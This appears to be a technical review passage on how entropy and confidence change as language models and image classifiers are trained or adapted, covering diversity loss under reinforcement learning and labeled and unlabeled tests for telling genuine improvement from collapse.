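High entropy can also indicate when a model should reconsider. Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reflective Confidence*, monitored Qwen3-8B's confidence over its most recent tokens as it worked on AIME 2025 problems. When confidence dropped below a threshold, they asked the model to review its reasoning, find the error and continue. They compared this with two simpler ways of responding to low confidence.

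| Response to low confidence | Accuracy | Interrupted chains that ended correctly | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon the chain | 73.3% | – | 15.6 |
| Go back one sentence and try again | 76.7% | 35.4% | 16.5 |
| Review the reasoning | 83.3% | 65.8% | 18.0 |

The difference between reviewing and trying again is two problems out of only 30. The paper's formula for confidence also seems to lack a minus sign. It averages the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which gives −0.69 for a 50–50 split between two tokens and −2.31 for a 99–1 split, so as printed, the less certain prediction would get the higher confidence score.

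*REWIND* (2026) uses changes in token entropy to choose where a model should go back and rewrite. Across three model families and five tests, this was 0.51 to 10 points more accurate than a similar method that chose the places at random. The study also compared right and wrong responses to the same MATH500 questions, which controls for difficulty. The wrong responses had higher average token entropy on 88% of the questions.

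Other evidence suggests that the entropy of a model's first attempt poorly predicts whether its second will succeed. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), the association was small and statistically insignificant for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

A low-confidence trigger also misses errors the model is certain of. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) traced the wrong answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about images, gave to multiple-choice questions. In 33.8% of these cases, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and kept it until the end. Entropy may still be high enough to trigger a revision if the lead is narrow, but it will be too low if the model is nearly certain of the wrong option.

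## What can be lost when entropy falls and accuracy rises?

A model can become more accurate as its entropy falls and still get worse in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Given many tries at each problem, it may solve fewer problems than before, or it may write nearly the same story for every request. This can happen even when training rewards only correct answers, so it differs from the collapse of models trained on their own confidence.

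### Ignorance and variety

Suppose a model gives Sydney and Canberra 50% each when asked for the capital of Australia. When asked for the opening of a story about a lighthouse, it is equally likely to begin with the keeper, a storm, a ship or a letter. The entropy is 0.69 nats for the capital and 1.39 nats for the story. The model is uncertain about the capital because it doesn't know the answer, and learning it would remove the uncertainty. More knowledge wouldn't single out one opening for the story, because all four are good.

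The floor $H(Y \mid X)$ from the weather example reflects this difference. It is zero for the capital. For the story, let $Y$ be the opening that a human writer would choose. If writers choose the four openings equally often, the floor is 1.39. A model that begins with the storm 97% of the time and with each of the others 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.17, but its log loss on the writers' openings is 3.46. The low entropy is an error here, but a judge who reads one story at a time would miss it, since the storm is a good opening.

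### Trading entropy for reward

In reinforcement learning with verified rewards, a program checks each response against an answer key or runs tests on it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance $R$ and entropy $H$ follow

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b-a$ at zero entropy.

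The experiments covered eleven open models. According to a 2025 blog summary of the paper, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in that time. The formula also gives 76% if entropy starts at 0.3, but this only checks that the figures are consistent and is not independent evidence.

Progress then stalls because the model stops exploring. If all the responses to a problem are nearly identical, none of them earns an above-average reward, and the model has nothing to learn from.

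The formula describes training in which nothing keeps entropy up. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems in many ways. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

| | Entropy | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
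| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Bonus for entropy when it falls too low | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |

The model with the entropy bonus was as accurate as the one whose entropy had fallen nearly to zero, so higher accuracy doesn't require lower entropy. Going from one update per batch to four cut entropy by 85% and raised accuracy by about one point, but lowered the score over 64 tries by three points.

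Clip-Cov is one of two methods that Cui and colleagues designed to slow the fall in entropy. Their approach beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% on a 32-billion-parameter one, according to the documentation of verl, a training library. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Clip-Cov was no more accurate than GRPO with four updates, but it solved more problems over 64 tries.

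### Why correct answers lower entropy

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and both have an advantage of 1. Training raises the sampled token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. The likely token's logit rises by 0.1 in 90% of cases and falls by 0.9 in the other 10%, which averages to zero. So a token doesn't become more likely just because it is sampled more often. Entropy falls when the likely tokens also have higher advantages, and Cui and colleagues found that this was mostly the case throughout training.

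Jin and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Entropy was 0.015 after training on only non-negative advantages and 0.884 after training on only non-positive ones. The calculation above doesn't explain a difference this large, because equal advantages cancel whether they are positive or negative. Limiting the size of updates and updating repeatedly on the same samples probably contribute, since both affected entropy in other experiments.

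GRPO also made the model more confident in both its right and wrong responses, and the gap in confidence between them narrowed. Some of the extra confidence was justified because accuracy had more than doubled, but a narrower gap makes confidence a worse guide to which responses to trust. Rewarding entropy during training reduced this effect, and penalizing entropy made it worse.

### One try and many tries

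If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, it solves it at least once in $k$ tries with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Researchers call the average over problems pass@$k$. In this invented example with two problems, training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@64:

| | Problem A | Problem B | One try | 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 98% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

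Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard grade-school problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that training makes the base model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

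*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan et al., 2026) disputes this conclusion. A model that solves a problem once in eight tries is almost certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256. But the training can make the model's responses more alike, which may hurt performance on other problems. On two difficult tests, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

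When Yuan and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight samples were wrong, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This training can only make wrong responses less likely, since there are no correct ones to reward. After ordinary training, the model also solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Chance may explain some of these changes, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256.

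Small tests can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result for Qwen3-14B decisive, but pass@64 fell only from 0.667 to 0.633. Both figures would fit a test of 30 problems, in which case the model solved 19 problems instead of 20.

### Solutions the model stops trying

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used the Countdown puzzle to find where solutions disappear, because a program can list every valid solution to the puzzle. They followed two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, one trained with GRPO and one with PPO, another standard algorithm.

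| | One try | 64 tries | Share of valid solutions found in 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 26.8% |

Most of the loss happened at the first choice of a number and an operation, such as "4 ×". When Zhou and Li supplied a particular opening, the PPO model completed a solution from it 11.3% of the time at step 50 and 21.2% at step 275, but it had stopped producing that opening on its own.

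*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that only about 20% of tokens in a chain of thought have high entropy, and that these tokens act as forks between lines of reasoning. A few tokens may therefore matter much more than average token entropy suggests.

Raising the temperature restored little of what the PPO model had lost. On 100 puzzles, raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 12.7% but lowered single-try accuracy from 27.8% to 26.4%. Blending the weights of the later layers with those from step 50 raised the share to 15.2% without lowering accuracy. These results fit the argument in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) that controlling entropy everywhere at once is a poor remedy for falling many-try accuracy.

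### Training on human preferences

Training on human preferences can reduce variety even when people barely prefer one output to another. The usual method assumes that if one response has a reward $d$ higher than another, people prefer it with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Suppose people prefer the storm opening to each of the other three only 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.1. All four openings start at 25%. The earlier formula for the best update under a penalty of strength $\beta$, $\pi^* \propto \pi\,e^{r/\beta}$, then gives:

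| Penalty $\beta$ | Storm | Each other opening | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25% | 25% | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 17% | 1.27 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 0.7% | 0.12 |

With a weak penalty, the model begins with the storm almost every time, although nearly half the readers would have preferred something else.

Peter West and Christopher Potts argue against such narrowing in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025). The simplest example is a request for a random digit, where a good model should give each digit 10% of the time, for an entropy of 2.30 nats. Calibration can also get worse. The instruction-tuned models discussed earlier were typically overconfident, possibly because reward models give higher scores to confident responses.

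However, preference training doesn't always narrow a model's mathematics. Zhou and Li measured OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, after each stage of its training: fine-tuning on examples, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning with verified rewards. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses. They compared OLMo-3 with a Qwen model that went straight from its base version to reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

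| | One try | 64 tries | Entropy of the first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| OLMo-3, fine-tuning | 44.7% | 78.1% | 1.19 |
| OLMo-3, DPO | 50.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 |
| OLMo-3, reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 82.8% | 1.14 |

OLMo-3 became more accurate at every training stage, while the variety of its first calculations changed little. The two models differ in their training data as well as their stages, so the preference stage may not explain the difference between them. A model can also keep its variety in mathematics but lose it in stories, which these tests don't cover.

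### Rewarding confident prose

Writing has no single correct answer to check against, so a model's own confidence is a tempting reward. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on good writing and kept a frozen copy, $\pi_s$. They then trained the fine-tuned model further, rewarding each token $y$ by its log-probability under the frozen copy, $\log \pi_s(y)$. Other language models judged the results.

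| | Long texts | Continuing a narrative | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7 | 76.3 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 83.1 | 85.8 | 63.1 |
| Confidence reward | 84.5 | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| Corrected reward | 86.3 | 86.4 | 67.8 |

The confidence reward improved eight of the nine scores in the full comparison, but the model's entropy kept falling and its writing drifted toward repetitive, formulaic phrases. Wang and colleagues explain this with a short proof. The expected reward for a token is

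$$\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi_s(v),$$

which is an average of fixed numbers and can't exceed the largest of them. The model reaches that maximum by always writing the frozen copy's favorite token, however small its lead.

Their correction gives extra reward to tokens that fine-tuning made more likely:

$$r(y) = \log \pi_s(y) + 3\,(1-\pi_s(y))^2 \log\frac{\pi_s(y)}{\pi_b(y)},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the model before fine-tuning. The squared factor removes the extra reward for tokens that are already nearly certain. Suppose "storm" has a probability of 0.6 both before and after fine-tuning, while "letter" rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The confidence reward favors "storm" (−0.51 against −1.20), but the corrected reward favors "letter" (0.41 against −0.51).

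The corrected reward was also better at identifying good sentences. Judges picked the strongest sentences in each text, and 35.8% of those sentences were among the ones with the highest corrected rewards, compared with 20.7% for the confidence reward.

But the correction doesn't remove the pull toward a single output. Both $\pi_s$ and $\pi_b$ are frozen, so each token's reward is still a fixed number, and the same proof applies. The model in the example would now always write "letter". In the experiments, entropy still fell with the correction, though more slowly. The judges' scores don't measure how much variety remained, because the judges rate individual texts and don't compare several responses to the same request.

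### When narrowing costs nothing

Narrowing is harmless, and often useful, when a question has one correct answer, the user asks it once, and the model settles on that answer. In Zhou and Li's example, a grade-school problem about baking cookies, the base Qwen model worked backward from the final number of cookies in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After reinforcement learning, it never did so in 64 tries and mostly set up an equation instead. Both methods give the right answer, so a user who wants only the answer loses nothing.

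The lost method could matter to a teacher who wants to show students a second approach. Variety also helps when a program can check each attempt, as with code that has tests, because only one attempt has to succeed. Further training needs variety too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when a problem has no correct samples, ordinary training has no successful reasoning to reinforce.

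## Which measurements separate improvement from collapse?

Correct labels for even a small sample of the new data are the best way to tell improvement from collapse, because a model's outputs alone aren't enough to determine whether its answers are right. Tests without labels can still detect particular failures, but each depends on an assumption about how the new data relate to the old.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to half of them is yes. The model is 60% confident in every answer and gets 600 right, 300 yes and 300 no. Three revised versions are all 90% confident in every answer, so entropy falls by the same amount in each. One has improved, one is only more confident, and one has collapsed and answers yes to everything.

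| | Original | Improved | Merely surer | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per question | 0.673 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Mean confidence | 60% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 85% | 60% | 50% |
| Changed from wrong to right | – | 280 | 50 | 200 |
| Changed from right to wrong | – | 30 | 50 | 300 |
| Log loss | 0.673 | 0.435 | 0.984 | 1.204 |
| Log loss after recalibration | 0.673 | 0.423 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
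| ECE | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Marginal entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 |

Entropy and confidence are the same for all three versions. Marginal entropy identifies the collapsed version without labels, but only the rows that use correct answers distinguish the improved version from the one that is only more confident.

### Tests with labels

The most direct test is to count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. Both counts are necessary because the collapsed version fixed 200 errors, four times as many as the version that only became more confident, but also made 300 correct answers wrong.

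If a revision were as likely to help as to hurt, the numbers of fixes and losses would typically differ by about the square root of their sum. For the improved version, they sum to 310 and differ by 250. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 18, so it is not a plausible explanation. A labeled sample of 100 questions, with about 28 fixes and 3 losses, would probably be enough to detect this improvement. Detecting smaller improvements takes more labels. With 30 fixes and 20 losses, the difference of 10 is not much larger than the 7 expected by chance.

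The counts also indicate whether another round of revision is worthwhile. The version that only became more confident kept 550 of 600 correct answers and fixed 50 of 400 errors. At those rates, the earlier formula for repeated self-correction gives an accuracy limit of 60%, which the model has already reached. The improved version's limit is 93%, although its fix rate would probably drop once the easier errors were fixed.

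Counting changes only where both answers are readable excludes gains that come from better formatting. Neither count measures a loss of variety.

Log loss, which also accounts for confidence, improves for the first version and gets worse for the other two. To separate missing information from calibration error, a researcher can tune each model's temperature on half of the labeled questions and compute log loss on the other half. This brings the version that only became more confident back to exactly 0.673, so the revision added confidence but no information. The collapsed version can't get below 0.693, the log loss of always answering 50%.

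Calibration is weaker evidence of improvement. The improved model answers 250 more questions correctly than the original, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05, compared with 0 for the original. A rise in ECE means users should trust the stated confidence less, and it has to be read together with accuracy.

A further test measures accuracy on only the most confident answers, which matter most to people who act on an answer when the model seems sure. Comparing a fixed share of answers, such as the top 20%, before and after the revision works best. With a fixed cutoff of 90% confidence, a more confident model would have more answers above the cutoff, so the two groups wouldn't be comparable. This test can reveal damage that overall accuracy hides, as with the model that trained on its own output for five rounds. It needs more labels than the other tests because the top 20% of 1,000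 questions is only 200 answers. If 85% of those are right, the standard error is 2.5 points.

### The temperature control

A revised model should outperform the original run at a lower temperature. To test this, the researcher lowers the original's temperature until its average entropy matches the revised model's. This step requires no labels. The researcher then scores both models on the same labeled questions.

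In the example, the control and the version that only became more confident both have a log loss of 0.984. The improved version has a much lower log loss, and the collapsed version has a higher one.

The control, which is the original model at a lower temperature, can be too easy or too hard to beat, so the revised model should also beat the original at its normal temperature. For example, a revised model with 90% confidence but 70% accuracy beats the control but not the original. If the original is underconfident, a revised model may beat it even though lowering the temperature would have improved it more.

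For language models, the control works best on final answers. The researcher samples the original model many times, records the share of each answer and sharpens those shares. Lowering the temperature at every token instead can change which answer is most common. As the shares are sharpened further, the control approaches the original model's majority vote. This comparison is important for models trained on majority votes, since their single responses may look better only because the trained model now gives its old majority answer every time. The model that He and colleagues trained on AIME problems passed this test.

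Agarwal and colleagues ran a test close to this control, although at the level of tokens, when they compared adjusting the scores with adjusting the temperature. Adjusting the temperature worked better on mathematics, so most of the benefit of adjusting the scores there probably came from sharpening.

### Labels for the old data only

Engineers often have labels for the data they used to develop a model but not for the data it receives in use. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm for this situation that indicates when to take an adapting classifier out of service.

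The method flags every prediction whose confidence is below a threshold. The share of wrong predictions then equals the flagged share, minus the predictions that are flagged but right, plus those that are unflagged but wrong. Only the flagged share is known for the new images. The method assumes that the share flagged but right is no larger on the new images than its value on the old ones plus the new share unflagged but wrong. Substituting this into the sum gives, for plain accuracy,

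$$\text{error on new images} \;\ge\; P_{\text{new}}(\text{flagged}) - P_{\text{old}}(\text{flagged but right}).$$

Suppose 5% of predictions on the old images were correct but flagged, and the method now flags 40% of predictions on the new ones. The error rate on the new images must then be at least 35%. The alarm goes off if this lower bound, after an allowance for chance, exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The allowance covers all checks together, so engineers can check as often as they like without raising the chance of a false alarm above a preset limit.

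With a fixed threshold, higher confidence alone could keep a model from triggering the alarm. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each updated model on the old labeled images again and choose a new threshold. If adaptation only lowered the temperature of a two-class model, the threshold would move with the confidence, and the flagged share would stay the same.

The guarantee covers false alarms but doesn't ensure that the alarm goes off when it should. If a model becomes confident in its mistakes on new images but not on old ones, the flagged share falls and the bound becomes too low to be useful. The alarm also tracks the average error since the start, which delays it. If a classifier has a 20% error rate for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 80%, the average takes another 91 batches to pass 25%.

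### Weighted Flips

Weighted Flips, the method that Press and colleagues developed to estimate accuracy from changed predictions, records a classifier's labels for 1,000 new images, adapts it for 1,000 steps with RDumb and checks which labels have changed. Each change counts in proportion to the classifier's initial confidence:

$$\text{WF} = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{label changed}} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the image's rank in confidence among the 1,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. A curve fitted to labeled photographs, some of them deliberately damaged, converts this sum into an estimate of accuracy in percent:

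$$f(x) = 0.00036x^2 - 0.32x + 75.66.$$

If 200 labels change and their average rank is 0.5, the sum is 100 and the estimated accuracy is 47%. If the 200 changes come from less confident predictions, with an average rank of 0.3, the estimate is 58%.

The reasoning is that images the classifier handles well already form tight clusters, so adaptation is unlikely to move them across a decision boundary. Many such moves therefore suggest that the classifier was poor before adaptation. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points over 23 datasets.

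| | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 26.02 | 99.90 |
| Confidence threshold set on labeled data | 11.81 | 99.90 |
| Comparison of outputs on old and new images (COT) | 8.17 | 30.38 |
| Weighted Flips | 5.75 | 21.61 |

The errors of 99.90 come from images altered to fool the classifier, which assigned its answers near-total confidence and was almost always wrong. Weighted Flips was off by 4.58 points on these images, about the smallest error it could have, because its curve never goes below 4.6%. Its largest error was on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are especially hard for classifiers.

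COT was more accurate than Weighted Flips on all four collections of damaged photographs, with an error of 2.23 points against 4.79 on ImageNet-C. Weighted Flips did better on average because COT had very large errors on a few other datasets. The weighting contributes little, since counting the flips and fitting a straight line gave a mean error of 6.14.

The method assumes that changes relate to accuracy in the same way on the new images as on the labeled ones used to fit the curve. This assumption held fairly well across network designs, but not on smaller image sets. Even with a new curve, the error was 9.10 points on CIFAR-100 and 16.64 on CIFAR-10, where only zero to five labels changed per dataset on average.

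Weighted Flips is also a poor guide to whether adaptation helped, because it counts a change from wrong to right the same as one from right to wrong. In the example with 1,000 questions, the improved version changed 310 answers and the version that only became more confident changed 100, so a count of changes would wrongly favor the second.

### A bet against unchanged entropy

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) introduces another method, POEM, which uses a series of bets to check whether entropy has moved above or below its usual range. POEM first computes the entropy of the original classifier's predictions on unlabeled, familiar images. It then gives each new image $j$ a rank $u_j$, the share of familiar images with lower or equal entropy. If nothing has changed, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5.

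The method starts with an imaginary wealth of $S_0 = 1$ and bets on each new rank:

$$S_j = S_{j-1}\,\bigl[1 + \epsilon_j\,(u_j - 0.5)\bigr].$$

A positive $\epsilon_j$ is a bet that entropy has risen, and a negative one is a bet that it has fallen. The method chooses $\epsilon_j$ between −2 and 2 using only earlier images. If nothing has changed, each bet breaks even on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An alarm set at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the test runs. If entropy has fallen and the ranks are all near 0.25, a steady bet of $\epsilon = -1$ multiplies the wealth by about 1.25 per image, so the wealth passes 100 after about 21 images.

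POEM also uses the bet to adapt the classifier. It gives each image a target rank,

$$Q(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon u^2 + \Bigl(1-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Bigr)u,$$

and moves the prediction's entropy toward the entropy at that rank among the familiar images. When entropy has been too high and $\epsilon = 1$, an image at rank 0.80 gets a target of 0.72. When entropy has been too low and $\epsilon = -1$, an image at rank 0.20 gets a target of 0.28. Tent would lower the entropy in both cases. If nothing has changed, $\epsilon$ stays near zero and so does the adjustment.

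Bar and colleagues tested this on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where a classifier doesn't need to adapt. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 with group normalization. The last column is the sum of the squared changes in the model's adjustable parameters.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Change in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 80.0% | 2.4% | 0 |
| Tent | 79.6% | 8.9% | 5.9 |
| EATA | 79.9% | 7.1% | 10.5 |
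| SAR | 80.0% | 2.5% | 8.1 |
| CoTTA | 79.9% | 3.4% | 29.1 |
| POEM | 80.0% | 2.4% | 0.2 |

The methods had nearly the same accuracy, but Tent made the classifier much more overconfident for no benefit. With a vision transformer, the differences in expected calibration error (ECE) were much smaller.

On severely damaged photographs, POEM raised the transformer's average accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 62.2% for Tent. The gain came partly from giving more weight to low-entropy images and skipping high-entropy ones, without which accuracy was 60.6%. With the ResNet-50, accuracy on images with snow fell from 40.3% to 21.6%, so steering entropy toward its familiar range doesn't guarantee correct answers.

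The test is very sensitive. The wealth grew to as much as $10^{200}$ on photographs that were only slightly too bright, so an alarm means that something has changed, but the change may be harmless. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a different mix of classes can also set it off. But the bets respond only to the average rank. If half the predictions became certain and the other half very uncertain, the average could stay at 0.5 and the wealth wouldn't grow.

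Matching entropies also assumes that the new images contain as much information about their labels as the old ones. When thick fog hides the object, a good classifier should be less certain, and lowering its entropy to the level it had on the old images would make it overconfident.

### Checks on the outputs alone

Marginal entropy is the best of the simpler checks for collapse onto one answer. For language models, it should be measured over final answers rather than tokens. It wrongly signals collapse when a batch really contains only one class, and it misses failures like those of Ding's networks, whose answers were balanced but no better than chance.

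Asking the same question in different words tests whether an answer depends on the phrasing. He et al. describe Co-Reward, a training method that also rewards answers for matching the majority answer to a reworded question. Plain rewording is a weak test of collapse because a model that always says yes gives perfectly consistent answers. Rewording that should reverse the answer is more useful. If a model answers yes to both "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is some other city the capital?", at least one answer must be wrong, and this can be detected without labels. Consistent errors still go undetected, since a model that treats Sydney as the capital can answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

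Measuring response length and repetition detects the very short or repetitive text that some confidence rewards produce. But a shorter response can also be an improvement if the model has only stopped rechecking a correct answer. These checks are most useful for choosing which outputs a person should read.

Drift from the original model, which He et al. measure with the KL divergence, is the weakest of these signals. Learning always changes a model, so the size of the drift alone can't separate learning from damage. In Bar et al.'s test, CoTTA changed the parameters five times as much as Tent but raised ECE by 1 point, compared with 6.5 for Tent.

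### Model Collapse Step

Researchers can also learn from a collapse they cause on purpose. He et al. propose training each candidate model on its own majority votes and recording how long it lasts before collapsing, to choose which one to train later on correct answers. They measure this with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses for which the majority-vote reward equals the reward an answer key would give.

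With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. The step at which a model collapsed, called the Model Collapse Step, predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did.

Three models therefore failed almost at once and four lasted more than 100 steps. A strong correlation could come mainly from the gap between these two groups, so it is less clear how well the method ranks similar models. The method also assumes that whatever delays collapse helps a model learn from correct answers.

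He et al. calculate that the test takes 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training on correct answers, based on 32 problems per step. With their default batch of 64, it would take only 2.8 times fewer. They also describe the test as needing no correct answers, but their formula for reward accuracy uses them.

The 1% threshold comes too late to serve as a stopping rule. If five of eight responses share a wrong answer and the other three have different wrong answers, those three rightly get no reward, so reward accuracy is still 3/8. Reward accuracy falls below 1% only when almost every response gets the wrong reward, typically because nearly all of them give the same wrong answer.

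### When to stop, reset or recalibrate

Experiments directly support some of the rules below. The others, marked as inference, follow from the reasoning and results above, but none of the studies discussed here tested them as rules.

| Situation | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| On labeled questions, losses outnumber fixes by more than chance would explain | Stop and return to the last version that passed | Inference, from the many runs in which accuracy peaked and then fell |
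| The revised model doesn't beat the temperature control | Keep the original and tune its temperature | Inference |
| Accuracy has risen, but confidence has risen further | Keep the revision and recalibrate it with labels from the new data | Experiments support temperature scaling; its use here is inference |
| A classifier's predictions become more concentrated than their running average | Reset the layers nearest the output | Experiments by Lim and colleagues on long image streams |
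| A classifier adapts to a long stream and no labels are available | Reset it about every 1,000 steps | Experiments with RDumb |
| The betting alarm goes off | Label a small sample before deciding | Inference |
| A language model trains on its own majority votes | Use no more than about 128 problems | Experiments on one model with 1.7 billion parameters |
| Responses suddenly become short or repetitive | Pause training and read a sample | Inference |

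Bar and colleagues suggest using their alarm to decide when to reset a model. An automatic reset seems risky because the alarm reacts strongly to a slight change in brightness. SAR's low-entropy reset carries a similar risk on easy images.

The limit of 128 problems may not apply to other models, since the critical number in Ding's theory varies by model. He and colleagues also trained the same model on just the 40 problems of a high-school competition. Its accuracy rose on those problems and on a separate competition, and it didn't collapse.

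Engineers should check for collapse before they recalibrate. Raising the temperature of the version that always says yes would lower its confidence to 50% and its ECE to zero, but it would still answer yes to every question. They should also set aside separate labels for the final evaluation, because choosing the best of many checkpoints on one set of questions inflates the accuracy measured on that set.
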